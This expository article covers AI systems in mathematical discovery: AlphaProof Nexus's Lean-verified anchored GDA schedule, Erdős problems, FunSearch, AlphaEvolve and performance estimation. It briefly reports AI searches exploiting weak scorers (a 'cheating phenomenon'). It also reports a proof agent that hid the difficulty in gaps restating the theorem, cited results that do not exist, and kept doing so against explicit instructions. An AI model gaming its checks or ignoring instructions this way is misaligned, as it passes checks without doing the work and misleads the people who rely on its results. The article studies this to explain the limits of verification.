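A construction is a specific object, such as a number, a set or a formula, described explicitly enough for others to use or examine. A proof derives a statement from axioms and stated assumptions in a finite sequence of steps, each following from earlier ones by the rules of logic.

The usual way to prove that something exists is to construct an example, called a witness, and then prove that it has the required property. Sometimes that proof is a short calculation. For example, one can show that 8,051 is not prime by giving the factors 83 and 97 and multiplying them. If the property covers infinitely many cases, one can't check them all individually, so the proof needs a general argument.

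Some proofs show that something exists without identifying an example. For instance, there are irrational numbers a and b for which a^b is rational. If √2^√2 is rational, then a = b = √2 is an example. If it is irrational, take a = √2^√2 and b = √2, which gives a^b = 2. One of the two pairs works, but we can't tell which from this argument. A proof of this kind could have settled the question about anchored GDA without giving anyone a schedule to run.

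### The theorem in logical form

Written out in full, the claim is:

- for every K > 0 there exists a schedule (α_t, β_t) such that,
- for every convex-concave L with Lipschitz constant K and a saddle point, and for every starting point z_0,
- there exists a constant C such that,
- for every t ≥ 1, ‖G(z_t)‖² ≤ C/t.

The schedule is the witness for the first "there exists", and the formula C = (21γDK)² is the witness for the second. With both supplied, Surina and colleagues' theorem is a universal statement about all K, L, z_0 and t, and all γ ≥ 2.

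Experiments can't establish a statement like that, because L can have any number of variables and t has no upper limit. They would not even have given strong evidence here, because the open question allowed for a rate slower than 1/t by a power of log t, and log t grows by only 20 percent between 100,000 and a million steps.

A negative answer would have required, for every schedule, a hard problem on which the rate fails. The team's Lean file covered only the positive answer, that some schedule works, so the search would have failed if the answer had been no. In the file for Erdős problem #125, by contrast, the agent could choose True or False.

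### Why the order matters

In the claim above, the schedule is chosen before L, so one schedule has to work for every L with the same K. If L came first, each problem could have its own schedule, and some trivial answers would count. For example, on L = x²/2, a schedule with step size 1 and no anchor moves any x_0 to x_0 − x_0 = 0, which solves the problem in one step. But on L = xy, which also has K = 1, the same schedule doubles the squared distance to the saddle point at every step.

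But xy has a special schedule too. Let α_0 = α_1 = 1 and β_1 = 2, with all other weights zero. (An anchor weight of 2 is outside the usual range, but the update rule still makes sense.) From (1, 0), the algorithm goes to (1, 1) and then to (0, 0), and it also reaches the origin in two steps from every other starting point. On x²/2, the algorithm with this schedule ends at 2x_0 and stays there, twice as far from the solution as it began. Tailored schedules like these don't help with an unfamiliar problem, because choosing one requires knowing a good deal about the solution.

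The schedule may depend on K, which is a much weaker form of tailoring. K is only an upper limit on how fast G changes, so a user can overestimate it, and the only effect is a larger constant. Some dependence on K is hard to avoid because, as the earlier calculation on Kxy showed, no fixed pair of weights a/√t and b/t is stable for every K.

The claim must also introduce C after z_0 and before t. If C could depend on t, the claim would be empty, since C = t‖G(z_t)‖² satisfies the bound for any algorithm, even one that diverges. Requiring a single C for all starting points would make the claim false, because on xy, doubling the starting distance quadruples the squared gradient norm at every step.

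C could also be chosen before or after L. A bare O(1/t) allows a different constant for every L, whereas the formula from Surina and colleagues depends on L only through K and the distance from z_0 to a saddle point. Extragradient, for example, converges exponentially on each problem kxy, so for each k there is a C that gives a bound of C/t². But its worst case over all k up to K is only of order 1/t, so no single C gives that bound for the whole family. Letting C depend on L would therefore greatly overstate the speed that users can rely on across this family.

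### Which part carries the weight

The schedule is close to the 2019 formula at p = 1/2, and anyone who saw that formula fail on Kxy for large K could have guessed to divide the step size by K.

Many other schedules also work, even a staircase. For example, β can be 1/4 for the first 32 steps, 1/16 for the next 128, 1/64 for the next 512, and so on, with each stage having a quarter of the previous weight and lasting four times as long, and α = √β/K throughout. Because the weights are constant within a stage, each move is at most √(1 − β + β²) times as long as the one before. Over a whole stage, the moves shrink by a factor of at least 20.

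To turn this into a rate, write R for ‖z_0 − z*‖ and λ for β/α, which equals K√β. Let r be the length of G(z) + λ(z − z_0), divided by λ. Within a stage r is proportional to the length of the move, so it too falls by a factor of 20. The current point z is no further than r from the resting point, which is no further than R from z_0, so z is within r + R of z_0. When a new stage begins, λ halves, and r becomes at most 3r + R. At the start r is at most 2R, at the end of the first stage at most 0.1R, at the start of the second at most 1.3R, and it never exceeds 2R again. The gradient norm is at most λ(2r + R), and hence at most 5K√β·R. Since β is always below 32/(3t), this gives

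‖G(z_t)‖² ≤ 267 K²‖z_0 − z*‖²/t.

For comparison, the published constant at γ = 2 is about 35,000.

Several quite different schedules answer the question, but there had been no argument for any of them. The argument is also short, but without it the best schedule would be only a conjecture. For someone who wants to use the algorithm, the two formulas matter more than the proof, because running it requires only the formulas.

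The search for a proof had to find a working schedule first, since no proof exists for a bad one. But a wrong schedule of this type is easy to detect on Kxy, and proving that a right one works does not change how it behaves.

### Three other results from the same system

The balance between construction and proof varies a lot among the other results in the May paper.

In 1970 Erdős and Sárközy asked about infinite sets of positive integers in which no element divides the sum of two larger ones. Part (i) of problem #12 is whether such a set can have at least a fixed multiple of √N elements up to N, for all large N. AlphaProof Nexus showed that it can by building one out of blocks. Block i lies between some number P_i and 1.1P_i. All its elements are multiples of an odd prime F_i, and all elements of later blocks leave remainder 1 when divided by F_i.

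Suppose a lies in block i, and b and c are larger elements. If b or c is in a later block, b + c leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by F_i, so it can't be a multiple of a. If both are in block i, b + c is more than 2a but at most 2.2a, so it can't be a multiple of a either. Each block has roughly as many elements as the square root of the next block's starting point, which keeps the running count of elements high enough across the gaps between blocks.

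The published proof treats the case of a single block differently. To exclude b + c = 2a, it thins out every block until no three elements are equally spaced. The thinning is unnecessary, because b and c are both larger than a and so b + c is always greater than 2a. Most of the work here is in constructing the blocks. The rest takes only a few lines, but it still requires a proof because the set is infinite.

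This problem also shows how easy it is to misstate a quantifier. In their overview of the nine Erdős problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues say the density condition holds "infinitely often", but the agent proved the stronger statement that it holds for all large N. A set could meet the weaker condition at the end of every block and fail it in every gap.

The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N such that every colouring of the integers 1 to N in two colours contains k equally spaced numbers of the same colour. Problem #138 is to determine whether W(k + 1) − W(k) grows without limit, which does not call for constructing a particular object. The agent proved that the difference is at least k.

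The proof nevertheless contains a construction. It starts from a colouring of 1 to W(k) − 1 that has no k equally spaced numbers of one colour, and adds k further numbers. Each new number becomes red unless that would complete a red progression of length k + 1, in which case it becomes blue. This fails only if a red progression of length k, with step d, and a blue one, with step e, would both continue to the same new number n. Both progressions must contain at least one of the added numbers, so d and e are at most k − 1. The number n − de then belongs to both progressions and would have to be both red and blue, which is impossible. The rule therefore produces a colouring for every k. The true difference between W(k + 1) and W(k) can be much larger than k. For example, W(3) is 9 and W(4) is 35, a difference of 26.

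Problem 57 on the mathematician Ben Green's list is whether two classes of complex-valued functions with a quadratic structure are always the same on an Abelian group, a set with a commutative addition. One group on which the classes differ would refute the conjecture that they are. The agent could not settle the problem directly, but a numerical search found a candidate, the integers modulo 3, with a linear test that appeared to separate the two classes. The search used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so the separation might have been a rounding error. The team then wrote the claim that this candidate refutes the conjecture in Lean, and the agent proved it, so the construction and the proof came from separate steps.

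Ernest Ryu, a co-author of the 2019 theorem, now works on a system that makes this separation routine. In *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta (2026) first design a method numerically. Language models then look for exact formulas and a convergence proof, Lean checks the proof, and people interpret the result. AlphaProof Nexus instead searched for the formulas and the proof together.

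### What the Lean check covers

The Lean proof is in LastIterateConvergence.lean, in Google DeepMind's public repository of AlphaProof Nexus results. The three steps of the readable version in the April preprint use only the properties of G, and L does not appear in them.

In Lean, an expression can use only names introduced earlier in the file, so the agent could tailor the schedule to L only if the markers came after L was introduced. The formulas it found contain only K, t and γ, so they prove the stronger claim, that one schedule works for all L, even if the file allowed the schedule to depend on L.

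Familiar notation in a Lean statement can also mislead readers. For example, Lean treats 1/2 as 0 when it reads the numbers as whole numbers, so a square root written as (t + γ)^(1/2) without specifying real exponents becomes (t + γ)^0, which is 1. The step size would then stay constant, and any theorem would be about a different algorithm.

SafeVerify, the final check on a finished file, forbids certain axioms, including sorryAx. Lean adds sorryAx whenever a proof contains "sorry", so a hidden gap shows up in the list of axioms. If this check fails in the basic agent, the system discards the edit and returns to the previous sketch.

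Neither Lean nor SafeVerify can check whether a value the agent filled in is a real answer. The theorem for problem #125 has the form "answer(...) if and only if the lower density is positive", with the answer left open. An agent could fill in "the lower density is positive", which would make both sides identical and the theorem true but useless. The actual agent filled in False, which does answer the question. For anchored GDA, too, a person has to check that a user could run the schedule.

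Only the explicit constant depended on the full derivation in Lean. The preprint justifies the two inequalities in Step 2 only for large t, but that is enough for the O(1/t) rate. There are finitely many earlier steps, and each moves a bounded distance, so a larger constant can cover them. How large t must be depends on γ but not on L, so this constant still works for all problems with the same K and the same starting distance.

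In their proof by hand, Cai and Zheng replace the square root in the contraction factor by a simple upper bound, which reduces their version of the first inequality to

−64γ² + 80γ + 79 ≤ 0.

At γ = 2 the left-hand side is −17, and it keeps falling as γ grows. Anyone can now check an explicit constant by hand, without trusting Lean or Google DeepMind.

### What the check leaves to people

The two Erdős problems with a misread "density" show how much depends on matching the formal statement to the intended question. A set's natural density is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers up to N that belong to the set. The upper and lower densities are the highest and lowest values that this share keeps approaching, and they exist even if there is no limit. For numbers whose first decimal digit is 1, the share keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9, so the lower density is 1/9, the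 upper density is 5/9, and there is no natural density.

Part (i) of Erdős problem #741 concerns a set A whose sums a + a' have positive density. The question is whether one can always split A into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. The agent proved that the answer is no for natural density. Thomas Bloom, who runs the online catalogue of Erdős problems, then pointed out that Erdős probably meant upper density, and the agent proved that the answer is yes in that case. Lean correctly accepted both proofs, because they concern different statements.

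In problem #125, the change of definition made the result more informative without reversing it. A set can fail to have positive natural density only because the limit does not exist. The amended theorem shows that the lower density is zero, but leaves open whether the upper density is also zero.

Similarly, the agent first solved a version of Green's problem with real-valued functions, and Green then clarified that he had meant complex-valued ones.

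Tsoukalas and colleagues used two safeguards against such mismatches. For the Erdős problems, experts on the team compared the Lean statement with the original after each success. For the conjectures about integer sequences, which Gemini had translated into Lean, the agent first had to prove that the formal definition produced the known first terms. A comparable test for anchored GDA would be to prove in Lean that L = xy satisfies all the assumptions. Without such an example, a theorem could be true only because its assumptions contradict each other.

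Lean also can't check whether a problem is open. The Erdős statements come from Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures*, a public repository whose contributors write statements in Lean, link each one to its source and assign it a category. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) count 2,615 statements in the collection, of which 1,029 are open research conjectures. These categories are only as reliable as people's knowledge of the literature. After the team published its solution to problem #12, readers noticed that a small change to the construction in the original 1970 paper also answers the question. Another of the nine, problem #846, follows from an argument that three mathematicians had published in 2024. The Lean file on anchored GDA likewise can't show whether Chen's dissertation had the result first.

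## Earlier AI searches for mathematical constructions

AlphaProof Nexus borrows its pool of sketches from AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system that grew out of the company's 2023 system FunSearch. In both older systems, a language model writes programs rather than proofs. Each program produces a mathematical object, and a scorer gives the object a number. The model then writes variations on the programs with the best scores.

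### FunSearch and the cap set problem

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues tried FunSearch on the cap set problem. The problem concerns vectors of length n whose entries are 0, 1 or 2, added entry by entry modulo 3, so that 1 + 2 = 0. A cap set is a collection of these vectors in which no three different ones add up to zero, and the problem is to find the largest. The 2^n vectors that contain only 0s and 1s always form a cap set, which has 256 vectors for n = 8. Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to n = 6, and before FunSearch the largest known cap set for n = 8 had 496 vectors.

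The researchers wrote a fixed program that builds a cap set greedily, adding vectors in order of priority and skipping any that would complete a triple with sum zero. The model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. Every such function leads to a valid cap set, so the score can be just the size of the set. If all priorities are equal and ties go in numerical order, the greedy rule produces exactly the 256 vectors above.

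Each prompt contained two earlier priority functions, with the better one last, and the model had to write the next version. The pool consisted of separate "islands", and the system periodically emptied the worse half and restarted each with a copy of a good program from a surviving island. The reported results took about a million samples from Codey, a fast Google model for writing code.

The best program for n = 8 produced 512 vectors. For any two vectors, only one third vector makes the sum zero, so a checker only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that this third vector is never in the set. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) notes that such a claim is about one finite object and that a bounded computation settles it.

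The program was also short enough to read. The priority it gave each vector depended on whether the vector had the same entry at matching positions from the front and back. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used this pattern to write down the set explicitly by hand.

A finite object can also support a claim about infinitely many dimensions if a theorem connects the two. Joining the vectors of a cap set end to end in all possible pairs gives a cap set with twice the dimension and the square of the size. Repeating this with the 512 vectors gives cap sets whose size grows like 2.181^n, where n is the dimension. Admissible sets, which are finite recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones, give faster growth. FunSearch found an admissible set of 792 vectors that raised the best known growth constant from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in the program, restricted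 the search to sets with that symmetry, and reached about 2.220.

The record for n = 8 has lasted longer than the one for the growth constant. Karapetyan and Karapetyan (2026), in *New Method for Constructing Complete Cap Sets*, still give 512 as the best lower bound. Naslund's construction raised the lower bound on the growth constant to 2.22175, and *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (November 2026) then raised it above 2.2292. The best upper bound that Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite is 2.756, so the true value may be much higher.

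### AlphaEvolve and the 4×4 matrices

FunSearch evolves one function of up to 10 or 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines and needs thousands of samples instead of FunSearch's millions, according to a comparison in Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. AlphaEvolve also uses stronger language models and gives them more feedback.

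Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a scheme for multiplying 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of blocks, so using Strassen's scheme once on the blocks and again to multiply the blocks themselves takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

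A scheme with 48 multiplications computes 48 products, each a combination of entries of A times a combination of entries of B, and assembles every entry of AB from them. One can check that the scheme works for all matrices A and B by comparing coefficients, which gives 16³ = 4,096 equations because A, B and AB have 16 entries each.

Saving one multiplication matters because the entries can themselves be large blocks. Repeated use of Strassen's scheme multiplies n×n matrices with about n^2.807 operations, and repeated use of the new one with about n^2.792. For this to work, the scheme must not assume that ab = ba, since blocks generally don't commute. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out that Shmuel Winograd had a method with 48 multiplications for ordinary numbers as early as 1968. It uses the identity

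x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂,

in which the products x₁x₂ depend only on a row of A and the products y₁y₂ only on a column of B, so they can be reused. The count is 32 + 8 + 8 = 48, but the identity fails if the entries don't commute. AlphaEvolve's record is therefore for schemes that also work on blocks.

*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) soon removed the need for complex numbers. A catalogue at the University of Lille still lists 48 as the record, and Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists reaching 47 as an unsolved problem. AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, had reached 47, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. For very large matrices, other methods need far fewer multiplications. OpenAI has lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication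 to 9/4, and Shpilka (2026) explains the proof in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

### Scoring a near miss

The kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in the plane and 12 in three dimensions. In dimension 11, AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound from 592 to 593.

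A search would have nothing to improve on if its score recorded only whether 593 balls fit. The score can instead measure how much the balls overlap. If the balls have radius 1, the centres of two touching balls are 2 apart, so one can add up 2 − (distance between centres) over all pairs whose centres are closer than 2. A total of zero means the balls fit, and a small total means they nearly fit.

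EinsteinArena, a platform on which AI agents post solutions and build on each other's, uses the same kind of score. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that the platform's organizers first set the target at 594 balls and later raised it to 604, which the agents reached. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still give 604 as the latest figure for dimension 11 in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*. Their system found better bounds in nineteen other dimensions in September.

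### Sixty-seven problems

Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It rediscovered the best known construction in most cases, found a better one in several, and did worse in some. They also reported the failures, including problems they had tried only briefly.

One of the problems is to find how low the peak of f convolved with itself can be, where f is a non-negative function with integral 1 on an interval of length 1/2. The convolution is the distribution of the sum of two independent draws from f. The peak for any particular f is an upper bound on the answer. A simple formula gives a bound of 1.5708, and the record before the study was 1.50992. AlphaEvolve could beat that record for a few dollars using a cheap language model.

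For most problems, Georgiev and colleagues evolved programs that searched for the object instead of writing it down directly. Each program was scored on the best object it could find in a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, starting from the best one so far. One call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates. In what they call generalizer mode, the program had to produce an object for every size n and was scored on its performance across a range of sizes.

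The searches also exploited weak scorers, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was that scorers checked a condition at only finitely many points when it should hold everywhere. For example, x(x − 0.1) is non-negative at every multiple of 0.1 but negative at 0.05. If a scorer tests only the multiples and a negative dip improves the score, a search is likely to find the dip. Some scorers consulted cheap language models, whose errors the search could also exploit.

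Where AlphaEvolve produced a pattern for all sizes, somebody or something else had to prove it. The main example is the finite-field Kakeya problem. Take the points whose d coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime p, and look for a small set that contains a line in every direction. For d = 3 and primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set of size at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

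For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points. Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, derived the formula and a proof from AlphaEvolve's program, and AlphaProof formalized the proof in Lean. The formula's two leading terms were already known, so it improved only the small remainder.

The same chain did not work in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, which AlphaProof could not handle, and there was no exact formula to compare with computed sizes. Georgiev and colleagues checked that proof by hand, and did the same in five dimensions. On the related Nikodym problem, AlphaEvolve's construction was too complicated for Deep Think to analyse. The team simplified it, added probabilistic ideas and obtained a better bound, and Tao wrote a separate paper on that result.

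Having a target helped AlphaEvolve on a variant of the Nikodym problem. Without hints, it found only sets much larger than the smallest known. Given the hint that the smaller size was possible, it improved immediately and eventually matched that size. The target rate of O(1/t) may have helped the agent with anchored GDA in the same way, although nobody on the team could guarantee that this rate was achievable.

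### How the schedule compares

The search for the schedule was set up in much the same way as these searches. The AlphaProof Nexus team fixed the anchored GDA update and left α_t and β_t open, just as FunSearch's researchers fixed a greedy algorithm and left the priority function open. The table compares the three results by what the system looked for, what guided it and what the final check established.

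| | Cap set, FunSearch | 4×4 scheme, AlphaEvolve | Schedule, AlphaProof Nexus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for | A function that ranks vectors | A program that finds a scheme | Two formulas and a proof |
| Feedback | Size of the cap set | Numerical score of the scheme | Lean's errors, AlphaProof's answers, rankings of sketches |
| Certified | One set of 512 vectors | One scheme with 48 products | A theorem about the schedule |
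| Scope of the claim | Finite: 130,816 pairs | All 4×4 matrices, through 4,096 equations | All smooth convex-concave L with a saddle point, and all t |

The matrix result shows that a claim about infinitely many cases may come down to checking a finite list of equations, but there is no such list for anchored GDA.

The feedback also differs, because unfinished proofs have no natural measure of how close they are to working, whereas overlapping balls can be scored by how nearly they fit. AlphaProof Nexus ranks proof sketches instead, and these rankings are less reliable than a count of vectors. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the top-rated sketches for problems the agent had failed to solve, they found that many left the whole difficulty in a single gap that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Others relied on supposedly known results that do not exist. The agent continued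 to restate theorems in this way even when explicitly instructed not to.

### A schedule that would win on score

One could search for a schedule as AlphaEvolve does, by running each candidate on test problems for a fixed number of steps and scoring it by the final squared gradient norm. On L = xy, where K = 1, a schedule that diverges can still score well.

Let β_t = 2/t, start at t = 2 from the point (1, 0), and compare the step sizes α_t = 1/t^0.5 and α_t = 1/t^0.45. The earlier calculation on this problem says that one step multiplies the squared distance from the resting point by

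(1 − 2/t)² + α_t².

For the exponent 0.5 this is 1 − 3/t + 4/t², which is below 1 at every step. For 0.45 it is

1 − 4/t + 4/t² + 1/t^0.9.

The last term is smaller than 4/t at first but shrinks more slowly. It exceeds 4/t once t^0.1 reaches about 4, at t ≈ 4^10, or a little over a million steps. From then on, every step pushes the point away from the resting point, and the algorithm eventually diverges.

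Until then, the bad schedule looks better because the squared gradient norm close to the resting point is about (β_t/α_t)², which is 4/t for the exponent 0.5 and 4/t^1.1 for 0.45.

| Steps | α_t = 1/t^0.5 | α_t = 1/t^0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00040 | 0.00016 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000040 | 0.0000010 |

The bad schedule leads by a factor of t^0.1, so it is four times ahead at about the time it becomes unstable. The instability doesn't show at first, because the spiral around the resting point has shrunk to a few millionths and takes a long time to grow back. It becomes visible after roughly 100 million steps. By ten billion steps, the distance from the saddle point is again comparable to its starting value.

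On a problem this small, a computer could run 100 million steps and catch the error. But with α_t = 1/t^0.49, the growth factor passes 1 only at t ≈ 4^50, or about 10^30 steps, which is more than any experiment will ever run. After 10,000 steps, this schedule still scores 20 percent better than the good one.

A proof attempt runs into the trouble much sooner. To keep the points bounded, the argument of Surina and colleagues needs 1 − β_t + 1.5α_t²K² to stay below 1. With the exponent 0.45 this becomes

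1 − 2/t + 1.5/t^0.9,

which is above 1 from t = 18 onwards. The inequality has to hold for every t, so a single value is enough to refute it. This failure alone would not show that the algorithm diverges, since the factor 1.5 is cautious, but it would stop the agent from building on the schedule. With the exponent 0.5 the expression is 1 − 0.5/t, and the proof can continue.

A more careful scorer could avoid this problem by calculating the growth factor at t = 10^40 directly instead of running the algorithm, but whoever wrote it would already have to know how schedules fail on xy. The calculation also would not cover any other convex-concave functions. Researchers can compute some methods' exact worst case over a class of functions, but only for a fixed number of steps at a time. They can use a high score to choose which schedule to try to prove something about, but here it would have led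 them to the wrong one.

### What scored search does better

For problems that do come down to one object, a numerical score has large advantages. The user needs no formal statement, so a mathematician who has never used Lean can set up the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how a user of AlphaEvolve explains the problem in ordinary language and supplies a simple first program and the code that scores the results. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem. The user can also see the score rise long before the search is finished.

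The scorer is still a kind of specification and can be hard to get right. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts in other projects spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues also got much better results when the person writing the prompts was an expert on the problem.

Scored search has also found constructions that would have been hard to guess. The 48-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices uses 48 pairs of combinations with complex coefficients, and Strassen's 49-multiplication scheme had been the best general one for 56 years. The schedule for anchored GDA, by contrast, is a small change to a formula from 2019. One could state the 4×4 problem in a Lean file and leave the scheme to be filled in between EVOLVE-VALUE markers, but the agent would then lack the numerical error that AlphaEvolve uses to judge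 whether it is getting closer.

The two kinds of search can also work in sequence. In graph theory, the reconstruction conjecture is that any graph with at least three vertices can be recovered from the collection of graphs made by deleting a different single vertex each time. Experiments with AlphaEvolve helped Tsoukalas and colleagues formulate two versions of this conjecture for bipartite graphs, whose vertices fall into two groups with edges only between the groups. AlphaProof Nexus then proved one of them.

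## Computer-assisted discovery of optimization methods

Researchers used computers to find step sizes for optimization methods, and proofs about them, years before language models could do either. The main tool is performance estimation, which calculates a method's worst-case performance over a whole class of functions.

### The worst case as an optimization problem

Drori and Teboulle (2012), in *Performance of first-order methods for smooth convex minimization*, started from the observation that the worst case of an algorithm is itself the answer to an optimization problem. Take gradient descent on a function f,

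x_{i+1} = x_i − (h/K)∇f(x_i),

where K is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. The problem is to choose a convex f and a starting point within distance R of a minimizer x* so that f(x_N) − f(x*) is as large as possible after N steps.

Nobody can search through all such functions, but the algorithm uses only the gradients at the points it visits. It is therefore enough to choose those points, together with the values and gradients of f there and at x*. The choices must fit some allowed function, so Drori and Teboulle required for every pair of points x and y that

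f(x) − f(y) − ⟨∇f(y), x − y⟩ ≥ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖²/(2K).

Every function in the class satisfies this inequality. Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur (2015) proved the converse in *Smooth Strongly Convex Interpolation and Exact Worst-case Performance of First-order Methods*: if the chosen numbers satisfy the inequality for all pairs, some function in the class has these values and gradients.

The more obvious approach of testing convexity and smoothness separately would not have worked. Suppose f(−1) = 1 with slope −2, and f(0) = 0 with slope −1. These values pass separate tests for convexity and for smoothness with K = 1, but no smooth convex function has them. A convex f must stay on or above its tangent at 0, the line −x. Since f(−1) = 1 is on that line, a smooth f would need slope −1 there, not −2. The inequality above excludes this case because its left side is 0 and its right side is 1/(2K).

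The remaining step is to replace the vectors with a matrix of their inner products. The error and all the inequalities are linear in the entries of this matrix and the values of f. The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, which means that some set of vectors could have produced it. Maximizing a linear function under these conditions is a semidefinite program, a standard problem for which good solvers exist.

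Every semidefinite program has a dual, and here a solution of the dual is a list of non-negative weights, one for each inequality. Adding up the weighted inequalities proves an upper bound on the error. A solution of the original program gives a function on which the method's error reaches this bound.

### One step of gradient descent

The case N = 1 and h = 1 is small enough to do by hand. Let K = 1, and write e = x_0 − x*, f* = f(x*), and g_0 and g_1 for the gradients at x_0 and x_1. Three of the pairs give

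f(x_1) ≤ f(x_0) − ½‖g_0‖² − ½‖g_1‖²,

f(x_0) − f* ≤ ⟨g_0, e⟩ − ½‖g_0‖²,

f(x_1) − f* ≤ ⟨g_1, e − g_0⟩ − ½‖g_1‖².

The dual solution gives each of them the weight ½. Adding the three halves and completing squares yields

f(x_1) − f* ≤ ‖e‖²/6 − ⅜‖g_0 + g_1 − ⅔e‖² − ⅛‖g_0 − g_1‖².

Both squares can only lower the right-hand side, so the error is at most R²/6, or KR²/6 for general K. The textbook bound is KR²/2, three times as large.

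The new bound can't be improved. Both squares are zero when g_0 = g_1 = e/3, which suggests a function with constant slope 1/3 away from its minimum. One such function is x²/2 for |x| up to 1/3 and |x|/3 − 1/18 for larger |x|. Gradient descent takes x_0 = 1 to x_1 = 2/3, where the function equals 1/6.

### From numbers to a theorem

For more steps, a computer can do the same calculation, but each N requires a separate program, whose size grows with the square of N. Drori and Teboulle's result for h = 1 begins as follows. The weights shown are for pairs of consecutive points, and they determine the other weights.

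| N | Worst case | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | KR²/6 | 1/2 |
| 2 | KR²/10 | 1/4, 2/3 |
| 3 | KR²/14 | 1/6, 2/5, 3/4 |

The pattern is KR²/(4N + 2), and the i-th weight is i/(2N + 1 − i). A solver returns decimals for one N at a time, so someone has to guess formulas like these and then prove that they work for every N. In this case, the proof required a technical lemma about a family of matrices.

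### Searching for step sizes

The best method uses the step sizes that minimize the worst case. Replacing the worst-case problem with its dual turns the search for them into a single minimization over the step sizes and the weights of the proof. Joint search for a method and its proof therefore predates AlphaProof Nexus, although this earlier approach produces numbers for a fixed N.

The step sizes multiply the weights in the joint problem, so it is no longer convex and is hard to solve. Drori and Teboulle solved a simplified version numerically. Kim and Fessler (2014), in *Optimized first-order methods for smooth convex minimization*, then found formulas for the resulting method, now called the optimized gradient method. Its guaranteed error is half that of Yurii Nesterov's 1983 accelerated gradient method, which adds momentum to gradient descent.

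Shuvomoy Das Gupta, Bart Van Parys and Ernest Ryu later tackled the full problem with branch-and-bound. Their algorithm divides the possible step sizes and weights into regions and calculates a limit on how good any solution in each region could be. It discards regions that can't beat the best solution found so far and subdivides the rest. When no regions are left, the best solution found is optimal, up to a small numerical tolerance.

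Performance estimation also changed researchers' view of long steps. A step longer than 2/K moves gradient descent away from the minimum of Kx²/2, so textbooks recommend shorter ones. But a long step can help if a shorter one comes before it. On kx²/2, a step of length h multiplies x by 1 − hk. For K = 1, steps of length 1.4 and 3 together multiply x by 0.8 if k = 1 and by about 0.60 if k = 0.1. Two steps of length 1.9 give 0.81 and 0.66. The first pair is better in both cases, even though its second step alone would double the distance from the minimum for k = 1.

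Parabolas are easy, however, and a proof for all smooth convex functions has to follow several steps together, since the error can rise in between. In 2023 Benjamin Grimmer gave such proofs for repeating patterns with occasional long steps. Jason Altschuler and Pablo Parrilo found a pattern that continues indefinitely, the silver schedule. In units of 1/K, its steps are

√2, 2, √2, 2 + √2, √2, 2, √2, and so on.

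Step i has length 1 + (1 + √2)^(m−1), where 2^m is the largest power of 2 that divides i. If N is one less than a power of 2, the error after N steps is of order 1/N^1.27. This is better than the 1/N rate of constant steps but worse than the 1/N² rate of Nesterov's method.

Kim and colleagues say the branch-and-bound work helped lead to both results. They add that in all these successes, people derived the general theorem from the numerical results by hand.

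### ChatGPT and Nesterov's method

Language models began to contribute proofs in this field in 2025. In October, Jang and Ryu (2025), in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, settled a long-standing question by proving, with ChatGPT's help, that the points produced by Nesterov's method converge to a single minimizer. This doesn't follow from the value of f approaching its minimum, because if f has many minimizers, the points can keep drifting among them. Ryu was also the lead author of the 2019 anchoring paper.

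As in the 2019 work on anchoring, they began in continuous time, with the equation

X″ + (3/t)X′ + ∇f(X) = 0.

For any minimizer z, the quantity

E_z(t) = t²(f(X) − f*) + ½‖tX′ + 2(X − z)‖²

never increases, so it has a limit. The new idea was to subtract this quantity for two minimizers a and b. Most terms cancel, leaving

E_a − E_b = tD′ + 2D, where D = ‖X − a‖² − ‖X − b‖².

The left side converges, so D does too. If the path kept returning close to both a and b, D would keep returning to values near −‖a − b‖² and +‖a − b‖², which is possible for a convergent D only if a = b.

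The argument is short, but Ryu and several other researchers had missed it in earlier attempts. The two authors guided GPT-5 Pro through a long exchange in which about 80 percent of its arguments were wrong. They discarded the errors, picked out promising ideas and asked the model to develop them. The model produced the final argument and then adapted it to the discrete algorithm. Later, a single prompt with a mild hint produced a correct proof on the third try.

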